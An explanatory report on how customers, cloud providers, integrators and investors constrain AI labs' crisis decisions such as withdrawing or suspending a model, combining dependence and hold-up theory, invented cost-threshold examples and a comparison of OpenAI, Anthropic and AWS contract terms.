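# How customers, cloud providers and integrators constrain AI labs in a crisis

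## Who depends on a frontier lab, and which decisions affect them

Late on Friday 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had received the government letter that led to the shutdown, an export control order against access by foreign nationals, at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

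Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They sell much of what they make to other businesses, often through cloud companies that also rent computing power to the labs and own part of them. A lab's dependent partners are the businesses that would lose money or a working service if the lab stopped or changed what it supplies. In June the order took effect at once and left Anthropic little to decide. In other crises a lab has more choice. If it finds a dangerous flaw in a model, for example, it must decide whether to withdraw the model, repair it while it runs, or carry on. Its partners bear some of the resulting harm, and some of them can influence the decision.

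The labs in turn rely on business customers. OpenAI (2026) reported that its products reached more than two million businesses in August 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. That month its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that revenue from businesses had overtaken revenue from consumers, months ahead of forecast, according to a person at the meeting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. By November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying that most of its revenue came from business customers, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Anthropic relies on them even more. Business customers who pay by use provided about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, roughly 80%, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's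 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

OpenAI's two million businesses presumably include both firms that run a call centre on the model and firms that have bought a few accounts for their marketing staff. The total therefore doesn't measure how badly any one of them would fare without a particular model.

### One request, from the user to the model

An insurance company's claims software might use an AI lab's model to summarise a file for a clerk. The firm that makes the software is an integrator, a company that builds a lab's model into products or systems it sells to others. Its software sends the file and the clerk's instructions through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that the lab or a cloud company runs. For Anthropic's Claude models, the integrator can use the lab's own API or go through Amazon Bedrock, Google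 Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, the cloud routes listed by the investment research firm Sacra. If it uses Bedrock, Amazon is the cloud partner, a term that covers any cloud company that supplies a lab with computing power, resells its models, or both.

Money moves along the same chain. The insurer pays the software firm, typically by subscription. The software firm pays Amazon by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Amazon passes revenue from the sale on to Anthropic, which also pays Amazon for computing power. The revenue a lab reports from such a sale depends on whether it counts the customer's whole payment (gross) or only what remains after the cloud company's share (net). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* flagged this as a question to be resolved in the prospectus. The answer affects any estimate of how much a lab would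 lose if one cloud company stopped selling its models.

Each party in the chain can cut off the access it provides. The insurer can close the clerk's account. The software firm can turn the feature off or switch it to another lab's model, which the clerk may not notice. Amazon can cut off the software firm's access or remove the model from Bedrock, though the model would still be available on the other clouds and on Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic can remove the model everywhere at once, as it did in June, or block only certain kinds of request.

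The owner of the chips is at the bottom of this supply chain. SpaceX rents capacity in two clusters of data centres to Anthropic under a contract that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. A supplier that used such a clause would take away capacity regardless of which models were running on it. But ninety days is much longer than the few hours of the June shutdown, so the clause would matter in a drawn-out dispute and hardly at all in a sudden one.

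Restoring a service can also take longer for customers further from the lab. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 would return to Anthropic's own products the next day. Anthropic gave customers of the three clouds no date, promising only to restore access "as quickly as possible". Integrators that had bought through a cloud had to wait for the cloud provider as well as Anthropic.

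### Five roles, and companies that hold several

A direct customer buys from the lab for its own use and can complain to the lab or leave. An integrator can do the same, but its own customers expect the product to work and may never have heard of the lab. A reseller sells access to the model itself. Labs control who may do this. Anthropic's terms for schools, for instance, forbid customers to resell the service without the company's express approval. A compute supplier, by contrast, sells to the lab. An investor owns part of the lab, or a claim on it, and gains or loses with its value.

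Amazon holds three of these roles at Anthropic. It has been investing in the lab since 2023, supplies it with chips and cloud infrastructure, and sells Claude to its own business customers through Bedrock (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings. In one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon earned more from the investment than from advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Google holds the same three roles, with a stake of roughly 14% that its contract caps at 15%.

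Microsoft became both an investor in OpenAI and its cloud provider in 2019, through a $1 billion deal that included supercomputing on its Azure cloud platform, according to Contrary Research. It has since become a reseller and integrator too, selling OpenAI's models to Azure customers and building them into its own Copilot products. Microsoft also committed $5 billion to OpenAI's rival Anthropic in late 2025, rents it computing power and offers Claude through Foundry. If one lab withdraws a model, Microsoft may recover some of the lost sales by selling the other lab's. That ought to soften its objections to a withdrawal, but the lab risks losing customers to a competitor on the same platform. The risk is considerable for Anthropic. Nearly half of its revenue flows through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users, according to Nolan (2026), in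 *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

Integrators can also be investors. According to the business blog Rework, Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, has a stake of roughly $5 billion in Anthropic, and companies that use Salesforce's AI features depend on Claude without being Anthropic's customers. Public shareholders became investors too in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

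A company's position in a crisis is therefore hard to infer from any one of its roles. As a reseller, Amazon loses sales when Anthropic withdraws a model. As a compute supplier, it may lose nothing, because Anthropic, Kahn found, owes much of the money it has committed for computing power no matter how little customers use its models. As an investor, it might well prefer a short outage to a scandal. Amazon's researchers also found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a discovery that preceded the government's order in June.

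### The decisions a lab may face

A lab faces six decisions when it finds a problem or hears of one from others. Judging by who pays whom, the first to lose from each decision are as follows.

| Decision | What happens to the service | Partners it hurts first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Products in use keep running | Investors; integrators and resellers later, if the next model is late |
| Delay a release | Existing models keep running | Integrators that planned products around the new model; resellers; investors |
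| Tighten the safeguards of a live model | The model turns down more requests | Customers and integrators whose legitimate work resembles the blocked use |
| Withdraw a model | The model disappears | Direct customers; integrators and their users; resellers |
| Cut off a user or a use | Everyone else keeps access | The customer concerned and anyone it serves |
| Replace the lab's leaders | Nothing changes at first | Investors; partners with long contracts |

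A training pause is a temporary stop to building or improving a model, while products in use keep running. It may not affect customers for months, but it affects the lab immediately, because most of the lab's computing spending goes to research. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn's account of the prospectus, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion to serve its customers. Much of a lab's capacity is paid for in advance, so a lab that paused would be paying for idle machines unless it could use them to serve customers. If customers had been waiting for capacity, some would then benefit from the pause.

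Withdrawal means removing a model that customers already use, and its damage is immediate and spreads furthest. The severity depends on which models remain. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so customers could move their requests to a fallback model, an older or weaker one that takes over when another is blocked or withdrawn. The switch might have been a small loss for a product that needed only a competent summary, but it could not restore a product designed around something that only the newest model could do.

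Tighter safeguards do a small amount of harm to many customers. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked the technique Amazon's researchers had found more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is awkward for an integrator selling a coding tool, because the product still works but is somewhat worse, and the integrator's customers will notice before the integrator does.

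Cutting off a single user usually costs a lab little by comparison, but the lost revenue can add up. Nolan reported Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. If that share held for the first half of the year, it would come to between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion. The same article reports that the top five customers accounted for about 25% of revenue over the first nine months, so the lab would face a much harder choice if one of them broke its policies than if a small firm did.

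Replacing a lab's leaders doesn't interrupt service, but it can alter every later decision about safety and supply. Who can replace them depends on the lab's governing documents. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Most holders of Class N stock are strategic business partners, and that class has no votes except where the law requires them. A partner that holds only Class N stock can have billions of dollars at stake and still be unable to vote to remove or reinstate a chief executive. It would have to rely on its contracts, future funding or persuasion.

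### What it means to constrain a lab

Partners can constrain a lab's decision to four degrees: they can raise its cost, delay it, narrow it or block it. In the first two cases the lab still does what it intended, but at greater expense or later. When a decision is narrowed, the lab does less than it intended, for instance by withdrawing a model from new customers only, or by shutting off one use when it had meant to shut off several. When a decision is blocked, the lab gives it up.

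Suppose a lab wants to withdraw a model over a weekend. Some customers cancel their accounts in anger, which raises the cost of the withdrawal. A cloud partner delays it by holding the lab to a month's notice, and a large integrator narrows it by obtaining an exemption for hospitals that use its product. To block the withdrawal entirely, someone would need a right that a court would enforce, control over something essential to the lab, or enough influence over the lab's directors to change their minds.

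Higher cost is the easiest degree to find evidence for, because it appears in accounts and filings, but it is weak evidence of influence, since a lab may pay without changing its decision. Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Rijo, eight times its revenue for the preceding half-year. A few weeks without sales of one model would not have threatened its survival. A long loss of customers might, because the company's commitments for computing power are larger than its reserves, and it told prospective investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet them. Delay and narrowing are harder to establish from outside, because they require a record of what the lab planned before its partners objected, such as an announcement it later revised or testimony from the people involved.

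All four degrees apply equally to a decision to carry on. A bank can raise the cost of keeping a model in service by threatening to leave unless the lab fixes a flaw, and a cloud partner can delay a new model's release by refusing to list it until the partner has seen the test results. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported, whether because a model is no longer available or because they no longer trust it.

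## Why dependence can give partners power: the theory

If a hospital cannot run its booking system without a lab's model, the lab has power over the hospital. The hospital has a strong reason to object if the lab plans to withdraw the model, but it has power over the lab only if the lab needs something the hospital controls, such as a large share of the lab's revenue. Emerson built a general theory on this distinction in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962).

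### What a lab needs and who controls it

Emerson, a sociologist, treated power as a property of a relationship. To call a company powerful means little until one adds over whom. In Emerson's definition, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can grant or withhold, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Each side's power then equals the other side's dependence:

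P_AB = D_BA and P_BA = D_AB

Here P_AB is A's power over B, and D_BA is B's dependence on A. The difference P_AB − P_BA is A's power advantage. Emerson specified only the direction of each factor's effect, so the equations can help compare relationships but can't quantify them. Two sides that depend on each other equally still have power over each other. If a lab and its main cloud partner would both suffer badly from ending their relationship, each can extract concessions from the other.

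Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) used similar reasoning to explain how outsiders influence whole organisations, an approach known as resource dependence. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, break their account of dependence into three factors: how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over it, and how few alternatives exist. Importance depends partly on magnitude, the exchange's share of an organisation's inputs or sales, and partly on criticality, whether the organisation could keep working without the resource. A company that supplies 5% of a lab's computing power would score low on magnitude but would still be critical if those machines handled every customer's login.

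Suppose a lab wants to delay a release by six weeks to finish its safety tests, but the cloud company that supplies most of its chips has already promised the new model to its own customers. The lab needs the chips and could not replace them in six weeks, but the cloud company may have little discretion over whether to supply them. Jaquette gives the example of electricity, which every organisation needs but which the power company cannot simply refuse to sell. If the contract obliges the cloud company to supply chips whatever the release date, it can complain about the delay but can't cut the lab off. It regains leverage when the lab next asks for more capacity.

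The lab may give way even if no partner threatens it. Pfeffer and Salancik, in Jaquette's summary, saw an organisation as a shifting set of coalitions in which the people who bring in scarce resources have the most influence. When the lab's managers meet to discuss the delay, the head of cloud partnerships may therefore have more influence than the head of safety testing, even if nobody at the cloud company has called. Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values so that complying is less painful. For instance, a lab might loosen its safety framework (its published rules on which dangerous capabilities require safeguards, delay or a halt) until an early release no longer breaks it, and to outsiders this would look much like an honest change of mind.

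Emerson also listed four ways to restore the balance. The weaker side can want less, find alternatives, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or join with others so that the stronger side has no alternative partners. A lab could plan for slower growth, rent chips from several clouds, or offer its cloud partner something that no other lab can. It could also agree on a common testing period with its rivals, if competition law allows, so that a cloud company would gain nothing by favouring whichever lab released first.

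Growth offers some protection too. Pfeffer and Salancik, quoted in Scott and Davis's textbook, write that large organisations can better "resist immediate pressures for change". Anthropic's cash reserves offer this kind of protection. But a lab that grows by taking on compute commitments, which are contracts to buy set amounts of computing power over several years, must keep paying for them during a crisis. Whether size makes the lab freer depends on how much of its reserves it has already promised to suppliers.

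### Investments that lose their value outside the relationship

A company may have many possible partners when it signs a contract and hardly any a year later. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to explain how this happens. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs the owner $1,500 a day, and the remaining $4,000 just covers the investment. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would earn the equivalent of only $1,000 a day after running costs.

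Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer little more than $3,500. The owner does better to accept than to switch publishers, and so loses almost $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the owner would have to accept anything above $2,500, and the possible loss would rise to $3,000. Economists call this hold-up, in which one side exploits an investment that pays off fully only inside the relationship. Oliver Williamson, whose earlier work Klein and colleagues credit, wrote of "ex post small numbers opportunism", meaning that one side exploits the other's lack of alternatives after the deal. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) later presented hold-up as an extension of Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist.

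The press owner can also exploit the newspaper. A newspaper that must print tonight has no time to find another press, so the owner can ask for more money by inventing breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove. Even a clear contract offers limited protection, because the newspaper loses readers during a legal dispute. Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, usually don't.

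An integrator is in a similar position when a lab withdraws a model. It may have spent a year writing instructions for that model, testing the answers and training staff. It would have to redo much of this work to use another lab's model, which adds to its switching cost (the money, time and lost quality of moving to another supplier's model). A lab could exploit this by retiring a cheap model to move customers to a more expensive one while citing safety as the reason, and the integrator would struggle to prove the real motive.

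A genuine safety withdrawal isn't hold-up, because the lab does not profit at the integrator's expense. But the integrator cannot easily tell the two apart, so it has good reason to ask for a continuity obligation, a duty to keep a service available or to give notice before ending it. Unless that clause had an exception for emergencies, it would also bind a lab that had found a real danger, but a broad exception would let a lab use safety as a pretext for hold-up. An outside body that could quickly check the lab's reasons would help with both problems.

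Klein and colleagues noted that a publisher might keep standby printing facilities that would otherwise not be worth the money, and they counted this as a cost of mistrust. The equivalent for an AI customer is a fallback model, which it tests and pays for in quiet times. The fallback protects the customer against an opportunistic lab and also makes an honest withdrawal less painful.

### Leaving, complaining and getting a hearing

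Customers who dislike a lab's decision can leave or protest. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A firm loses revenue when customers exit but learns little about what went wrong. It learns more from voice, and managers take complaints more seriously when the customer could leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality, and would have been the most effective critics, are often the first to go.

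Suppose a lab tightens the safeguards on a live model, and the model starts refusing some harmless programming requests. One integrator moves its traffic to a rival without saying why. The lab sees usage fall but can't tell whether the new filter, the price or a better competing product was the cause. Another integrator stays and sends the lab two hundred harmless requests that the filter blocked. The lab can use those examples to narrow the filter without giving up the protection. The second integrator has constrained the lab's decision and probably improved it.

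The same process can work against safety. If the lab doesn't fix a dangerous flaw, a cautious bank may leave while customers who mind the flaw less stay. With each such departure, the remaining complaints become a poorer guide to the danger. Loyalty, which Hirschman described as a reason to stay and protest, would slow such departures.

Managers cannot answer everyone in a crisis. In a 1997 article, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers prioritize stakeholders (people or groups with a stake in what a firm does) by three attributes: their power over the firm, the legitimacy of their claim, and its urgency. A group with all three gets the most attention. Its priority depends on how managers perceive these attributes, and a group can gain or lose an attribute as events unfold.

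Suppose a lab finds that its model gives dangerous help in biology and decides to cut off that use. A cloud partner that has to placate a large research customer has power, a legitimate claim under its contract and an urgent problem. A university team halfway through an experiment also has a legitimate and urgent claim, but it has little power and will need a stronger ally to take up its case. The people whom a misused model might harm have a legitimate interest too, but they don't know that they are the ones at risk, and their claim isn't urgent until the harm occurs. Managers who respond to whoever contacts them could therefore overlook the group with the most to lose.

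### An invented example: when should a lab suspend a model?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab learns continued use of a model might cause $20 billion of harm, of which the lab would bear 10%, or $2 billion, through damages and lost business. Suspending the model would remove the risk but cost the lab $0.3 billion and its customers $0.5 billion. If p is the probability of the harm, suspension is worthwhile when p times the harm exceeds the cost of suspending.

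For society, suspension costs $0.8 billion and the harm would be $20 billion, so the lab should suspend when p is above 0.8 ÷ 20, or 4%. A lab that counted only its own losses would compare $0.3 billion with $2 billion and suspend when p is above 15%. If p is 10%, the expected harm to society is $2 billion, well above the $0.8 billion cost of suspending. But the lab would carry on, because its own expected loss is $0.2 billion and suspending would cost it $0.3 billion.

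Some reluctance to suspend is still justified, because cancelled appointments and idle staff are real losses. If customers lost nothing, society's threshold would be 0.3 ÷ 20, or 1.5%. Their $0.5 billion loss raises it to 4%. The further rise to 15% is a distortion that occurs because the lab bears more than a third of the cost of stopping but only a tenth of the harm from carrying on.

| Situation | Lab's cost of suspending | Total cost | Society's threshold | Lab's own threshold |
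|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback model | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion | 4% | 15% |
| A fallback cuts both costs by 80% | $0.06 billion | $0.16 billion | 0.8% | 3% |
| No fallback, and customers pass their whole loss to the lab | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 4% | 40% |

A fallback model lowers both thresholds. At a 5% chance of harm, the lab in the first row would keep the model running against society's interest, while the lab in the second row would suspend it. At 2%, the second lab would also keep its model running when it should stop. The fallback reduces the losses from suspension but doesn't change the lab's share of the harm, so the lab's threshold is still nearly four times society's. A lab can sometimes reduce these losses further by stopping only part of a service. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes measures ranging from restrictions on particular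 users to a full shutdown.

The last row shows how pressure from partners can raise the lab's threshold. Customers might recover their $0.5 billion through compensation, or threaten to take future business of equal value to a rival. Either would make the lab take their losses into account. The lab would then bear the whole cost of stopping but still only a tenth of the harm, so its threshold would rise to 40%. To bring the threshold down to society's 4%, the lab would have to bear the rest of the harm as well.

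This arithmetic is simplified. If customers switched to a rival during the suspension, the rival would gain part of what the lab lost, so society's threshold would be below 4%. A real lab would also be unsure of p, and some of the people debating whether it was 3% or 12% would have budgets that depended on the answer.

### When customers push a lab towards safety

Customers can also make a lab more careful. A bank whose assistant gives clients false advice must answer to those clients and to its regulator, and it may notice the fault before the lab does. Klein and colleagues argued that the prospect of losing future business restrains firms when contracts are incomplete or expensive to enforce. If the harm in the example also drove away customers worth $3 billion to the lab, the lab would have $5 billion at stake, and its threshold would fall from 15% to 6%, close to society's 4%.

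Some customers would want to suspend the model at a lower probability of harm than the lab would. If these customers would together bear $6 billion of the harm, their threshold would be 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 8%. At a 10% chance, they would ask the lab to suspend the model, while the lab, considering only its own interests, would prefer to continue.

A lab with many dependent customers may also be freer than one with few. OpenAI could lose almost any one of its business customers with little harm, whereas a lab that earned half its revenue from a single partner would have to consult that partner on most major decisions. In Emerson's terms, the lab depends little on any one small customer because it can easily replace that customer, however badly the customer needs the lab. Revenue from a broad customer base also reduces a lab's need for any one investor. On this argument, growth in business use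 strengthens a lab's ability to stop, as long as the revenue isn't concentrated in a few partners.

This is persuasive as long as the small customers act separately. They could gain power by forming what Emerson called a coalition, in which the weaker parties deal with the stronger one as a single actor. A cloud marketplace might have a similar effect even if the customers don't organise, because the company that runs it can bargain over the revenue of thousands of businesses at once. Anthropic is exposed to this through the three clouds that resell its models, though some of those buyers could presumably go to Anthropic directly.

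The argument from customer discipline applies more narrowly, because customer pressure can make a lab's products more dependable while leaving its decisions about catastrophic risks largely unchanged. Customers have a strong interest in preventing faults that damage their own business, such as outages, leaks and wrong answers, but much less reason to act on a rare danger to strangers. If a model helped someone make a weapon, most of the lab's paying customers might suffer no direct loss, and their threat to leave would add little to the lab's $2 billion stake.

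### Four predictions

A theory of dependence can become too flexible. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) addresses the criticism that resource dependence had become "little more than an appealing metaphor". Power as Emerson defines it is also hard to detect in practice, because it is a potential that shows only when one side makes a demand and the other resists. A lab that expects a withdrawal to anger a partner may never propose one, and outsiders will have nothing to observe. The theory still leads to four predictions that records of actual decisions could contradict.

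1. Labs will pause training more readily than they withdraw models, because few partners have an immediate reason to object to a pause. The prediction would fail if labs withdrew models quickly but refused to interrupt training, which might happen if they feared falling behind rivals more than they feared angry customers.

2. A few large partners will sway a lab more than many small ones that bring in the same revenue. Large partners should obtain longer notice, exemptions or a change of plan, while small customers get an announcement. Frequent concessions to scattered users would count against this, unless a reseller or a public campaign had united them.

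3. Labs will stop sooner, and meet less resistance, when customers have a good fallback. A fair test would compare problems of similar severity, because a lab might prepare a fallback only for a model that it already intended to retire.

4. Partners will sometimes press a lab to stop. They should do so mainly when the harm would reach them, or when they can sell another lab's model in the meantime, as Microsoft can. If even partners in that position consistently fought to keep faulty models running, the case for customer discipline would be much weaker.

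## Customer contracts and continuity rules

Under the standard contracts, a customer too small to sway a lab by threatening to leave has few promises it can enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic promise advance notice of routine model retirements, but neither promises in its public terms to keep any particular model running, and both limit their liability if they stop.

Large customers negotiate their own contracts, and most of those are secret. When the software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026, the companies did not disclose the terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). A customer's order form overrides OpenAI's standard agreement wherever the two conflict, so an unpublished sentence can reverse a public term. The public documents show the starting terms for a customer with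 no bargaining power.

### What the standard terms allow

OpenAI issued a standard services agreement for businesses in May 2025 and replaced it in January 2026. The newer version keeps the main rules on refunds and excluded damages, according to extracts published by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated. Deprecation is the announced, scheduled retirement of a model, normally after a notice period. The labs set out these periods separately, in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

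Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets out its rules for Bedrock in several documents. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers uptime, the share of time a service works. *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) describes capacity that customers book in advance. AWS also has a separate notice policy for models launched since 7 September 2026.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock |
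|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Agreement: May 2025; notice policy: 2026 | Terms: undated; notice policy: November 2026 | Uptime: October 2023; reserved tier: November 2025; notice: September 2026 |
| Grounds for immediate suspension | Legal requirement; breach of the rules; "Security Emergency" | Risk to its services; breach of the rules; legal prohibition; material rise in costs; cut-off by a supplier | Security risk; possible liability; fraud; breach; non-payment; insolvency |
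| Normal notice before retirement | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | 6 months for most models; 45 days for the rest |
| Promised uptime | None in the agreement | None | 99.9% a month, with credits of 10%, 25% or 100% of the bill |
| Limits on liability | No lost profits; total capped at 12 months' payments, with exceptions | No lost profits or substitute costs; total capped at 12 months' fees; nothing for a suspension | Credits are normally the only remedy for downtime |
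| Government orders | May suspend; no liability for government action beyond its control | May suspend or terminate at once; no liability for events beyond its control | Events beyond AWS's control don't count as downtime |
| Reserved capacity | Individual arrangement; minimum commitments non-cancellable | No terms in the standard contract | Fixed price for 1 or 3 months; 99.5% uptime target |

The suspension clauses deal mainly with customers who misbehave. OpenAI's agreement defines a "Security Emergency" as use by a customer or its users that could reasonably create a security risk, a credible risk of harm, or liability. If OpenAI's own testers found that a model gives dangerous help in biology before any customer had asked for it, that discovery wouldn't obviously fit the definition. Anthropic may suspend access when there is a risk to its services, which describes an attack on its servers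 better than a model that endangers the public. AWS's grounds for suspension, which ConductAtlas reproduces from the AWS Customer Agreement, concern the customer's conduct and finances.

The gap matters less than it might, because a lab doesn't need a right to suspend a service it never promised to supply. Anthropic offers its services "as is" and "as available". OpenAI goes a little further and warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A customer could argue that this documentation includes the published notice periods. But the notice policy already allows OpenAI to withdraw services over safety and compliance concerns with only as much notice as is reasonably possible.

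In ordinary model retirements, customers usually get the promised notice period and little more. Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice for each retirement it both announced and scheduled in 2026. In 2025 it gave longer notice for some older models, including about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. OpenAI gave six months' notice for its original GPT-5, announcing the retirement on 11 June 2026 and setting the shutdown for 11 December.

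How much notice customers get before a model is retired also depends on who runs it. A 2025 version of Microsoft's policy for OpenAI models on Azure promised only 60 days' notice for generally available models, though it also set a retirement date at least a year after launch. OpenAI's own customers now get six months. For Claude, Anthropic's retirement dates apply on Microsoft Foundry and on the services that Anthropic operates on AWS and Google Cloud. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, and Google sets its own for the Claude service it manages. Anthropic can therefore retire a model on its own platform while a cloud company continues to run it.

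At least one OpenAI model on AWS's Bedrock, GPT-6.1 Sol, follows OpenAI's notice terms, including the exception for safety. Other recent models on Bedrock instead have a date before which AWS will not retire them. AWS also promises in its general customer agreement to give 12 months' notice, with exceptions, before it discontinues a service's material functionality. A customer would struggle to apply that promise to a single outside model, because AWS classes such models as "Third-Party Content", according to a ConductAtlas record of its service terms.

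### A bank whose model disappears overnight

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has paid OpenAI $1.2 million in advance for a year of reserved capacity. Three months later, OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw and withdraws the model overnight. The bank has $900,000 of unused capacity. It spends $400,000 moving to another lab's model and loses $2 million of business in the meantime, so its total loss is $3.3 million.

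The bank would first ask for the $900,000 back. Under the May 2025 agreement, fees are non-refundable unless the law requires a refund or the agreement specifically permits one. It permits a refund of unused prepaid fees if OpenAI ends the contract over a likely intellectual property claim because it can't practicably fix or replace the service. The agreement has no similar clause for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

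The bank might still persuade an arbitrator that the law requires a refund, especially if its order form named only the withdrawn model. Its case would be weaker if it had paid in general credits. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) make credits non-refundable except where the law requires a refund, and the credits normally expire after a year. The bank could probably spend them on a fallback model from OpenAI, but their value would depend on whether that model could do the job.

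Leaving OpenAI has its own risks. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, the customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide whether to end the agreement, and must then give 30 days' notice. A customer that has promised to spend a minimum amount may owe the unpaid balance immediately unless it terminates "for cause", and the agreement does not make clear whether a reduced service counts as cause. If the bank had agreed to pay monthly, it could owe $900,000 if it left, for a model it could no longer use.

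The bank almost certainly could not recover the $2 million of lost business, because the agreement excludes lost profits. It could try to claim the $400,000 as a direct loss, but it would first have to prove that OpenAI had broken the contract. Its total claim would be capped at the $1.2 million it had paid in the previous 12 months unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a careful withdrawal based on credible safety evidence would be neither.

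The bank would have had an even weaker claim if it had bought directly from Anthropic. Anthropic explicitly excludes the cost of substitute services and accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension under its terms. Separate credit terms govern refunds of prepaid credits.

The bank would have less money at stake through Bedrock, because AWS sells reserved capacity for only one or three months at a time and bills monthly. But the uptime guarantee would probably not help. AWS measures uptime only for models that are "available on Amazon Bedrock", which excludes a withdrawn model. It also counts a failed request only if the system returns a 500 error code, the usual sign of a server fault. Anthropic's own API returns a 404 code for a retired model, and if Bedrock did the same, those failures wouldn't count. If the bank stopped sending requests, AWS would treat each idle five-minute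 interval as fully available.

Even if its claim succeeded, the bank would get a credit against future Bedrock bills, not cash. It might also have to keep paying fees. According to ConductAtlas' *Immediate Account Suspension Authority*, customers still owe fees while AWS has suspended their accounts, but that rule concerns the customer's own conduct and may not cover a withdrawn model.

A bank that buys an AI model through a cloud company might also have a contract with the lab that made it. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, outside models on Bedrock can come with the seller's own licence. In March 2024, Claude customers on Google's cloud accepted a contract directly with Anthropic. A bank would need to know what each company had promised before it could complain to the right one.

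A more powerful customer can get better terms. A rare public example is OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, which the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026. OpenAI promises these buyers a proportionate refund if it discontinues contracted services. With that clause, the bank would recover $900,000, or 27% of its loss, if one model counted as a service.

The government agreement also removes OpenAI's general right to suspend service for policy violations. OpenAI may still suspend the government's access in a Security Emergency, but any suspension must last no longer than reasonably necessary. It must also keep performing the contract during a dispute. Federal procurement law probably accounts for some of these changes, but the refund shows that a lab can agree to repay a customer when it stops service without giving up its right to do so.

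### Legal duty and commercial pressure

Under the standard terms, a lab stands to lose much more if customers leave than if they sue and win. In the example, OpenAI's liability to the bank would normally be at most $1.2 million, and probably far less. If the bank would otherwise have spent $1.2 million a year for another five years, OpenAI would lose $6 million in revenue when it left, though it would save the cost of serving the bank. The bank can also leave without having to prove a breach of contract.

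Legal claims are also slow. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, disputes go to arbitration after up to 60 days of informal talks. Its exception for court orders covers misuse of the service and intellectual property, but not a customer's request to restore a model. Anthropic also requires arbitration, after 45 days, but lets either side seek equitable relief, such as a court order to do or stop doing something. A customer would still need a promise to enforce, and the standard terms contain no promise to keep a model available. These contracts can make a withdrawal more expensive afterwards, but they offer little prospect of delaying or blocking it.

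The labs' notice policies also suggest that they care about more than avoiding legal liability. Anthropic's terms let it end a customer's whole contract with 30 days' notice, yet it promises 60 days' notice before it retires a single public model. OpenAI tells developers that they may be able to book dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. The labs presumably want customers to feel safe enough to build on their models.

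Commercial pressure on a lab depends on customers being able to take their money elsewhere, and contracts can make that harder. A customer that has prepaid can't withhold money the lab already has, and one with a minimum commitment may have to keep paying after it has moved to another provider. Anthropic's ordinary customers can leave at any time, so in the first week of a crisis the lab has more reason to worry about them than about a customer with ten months left on its commitment.

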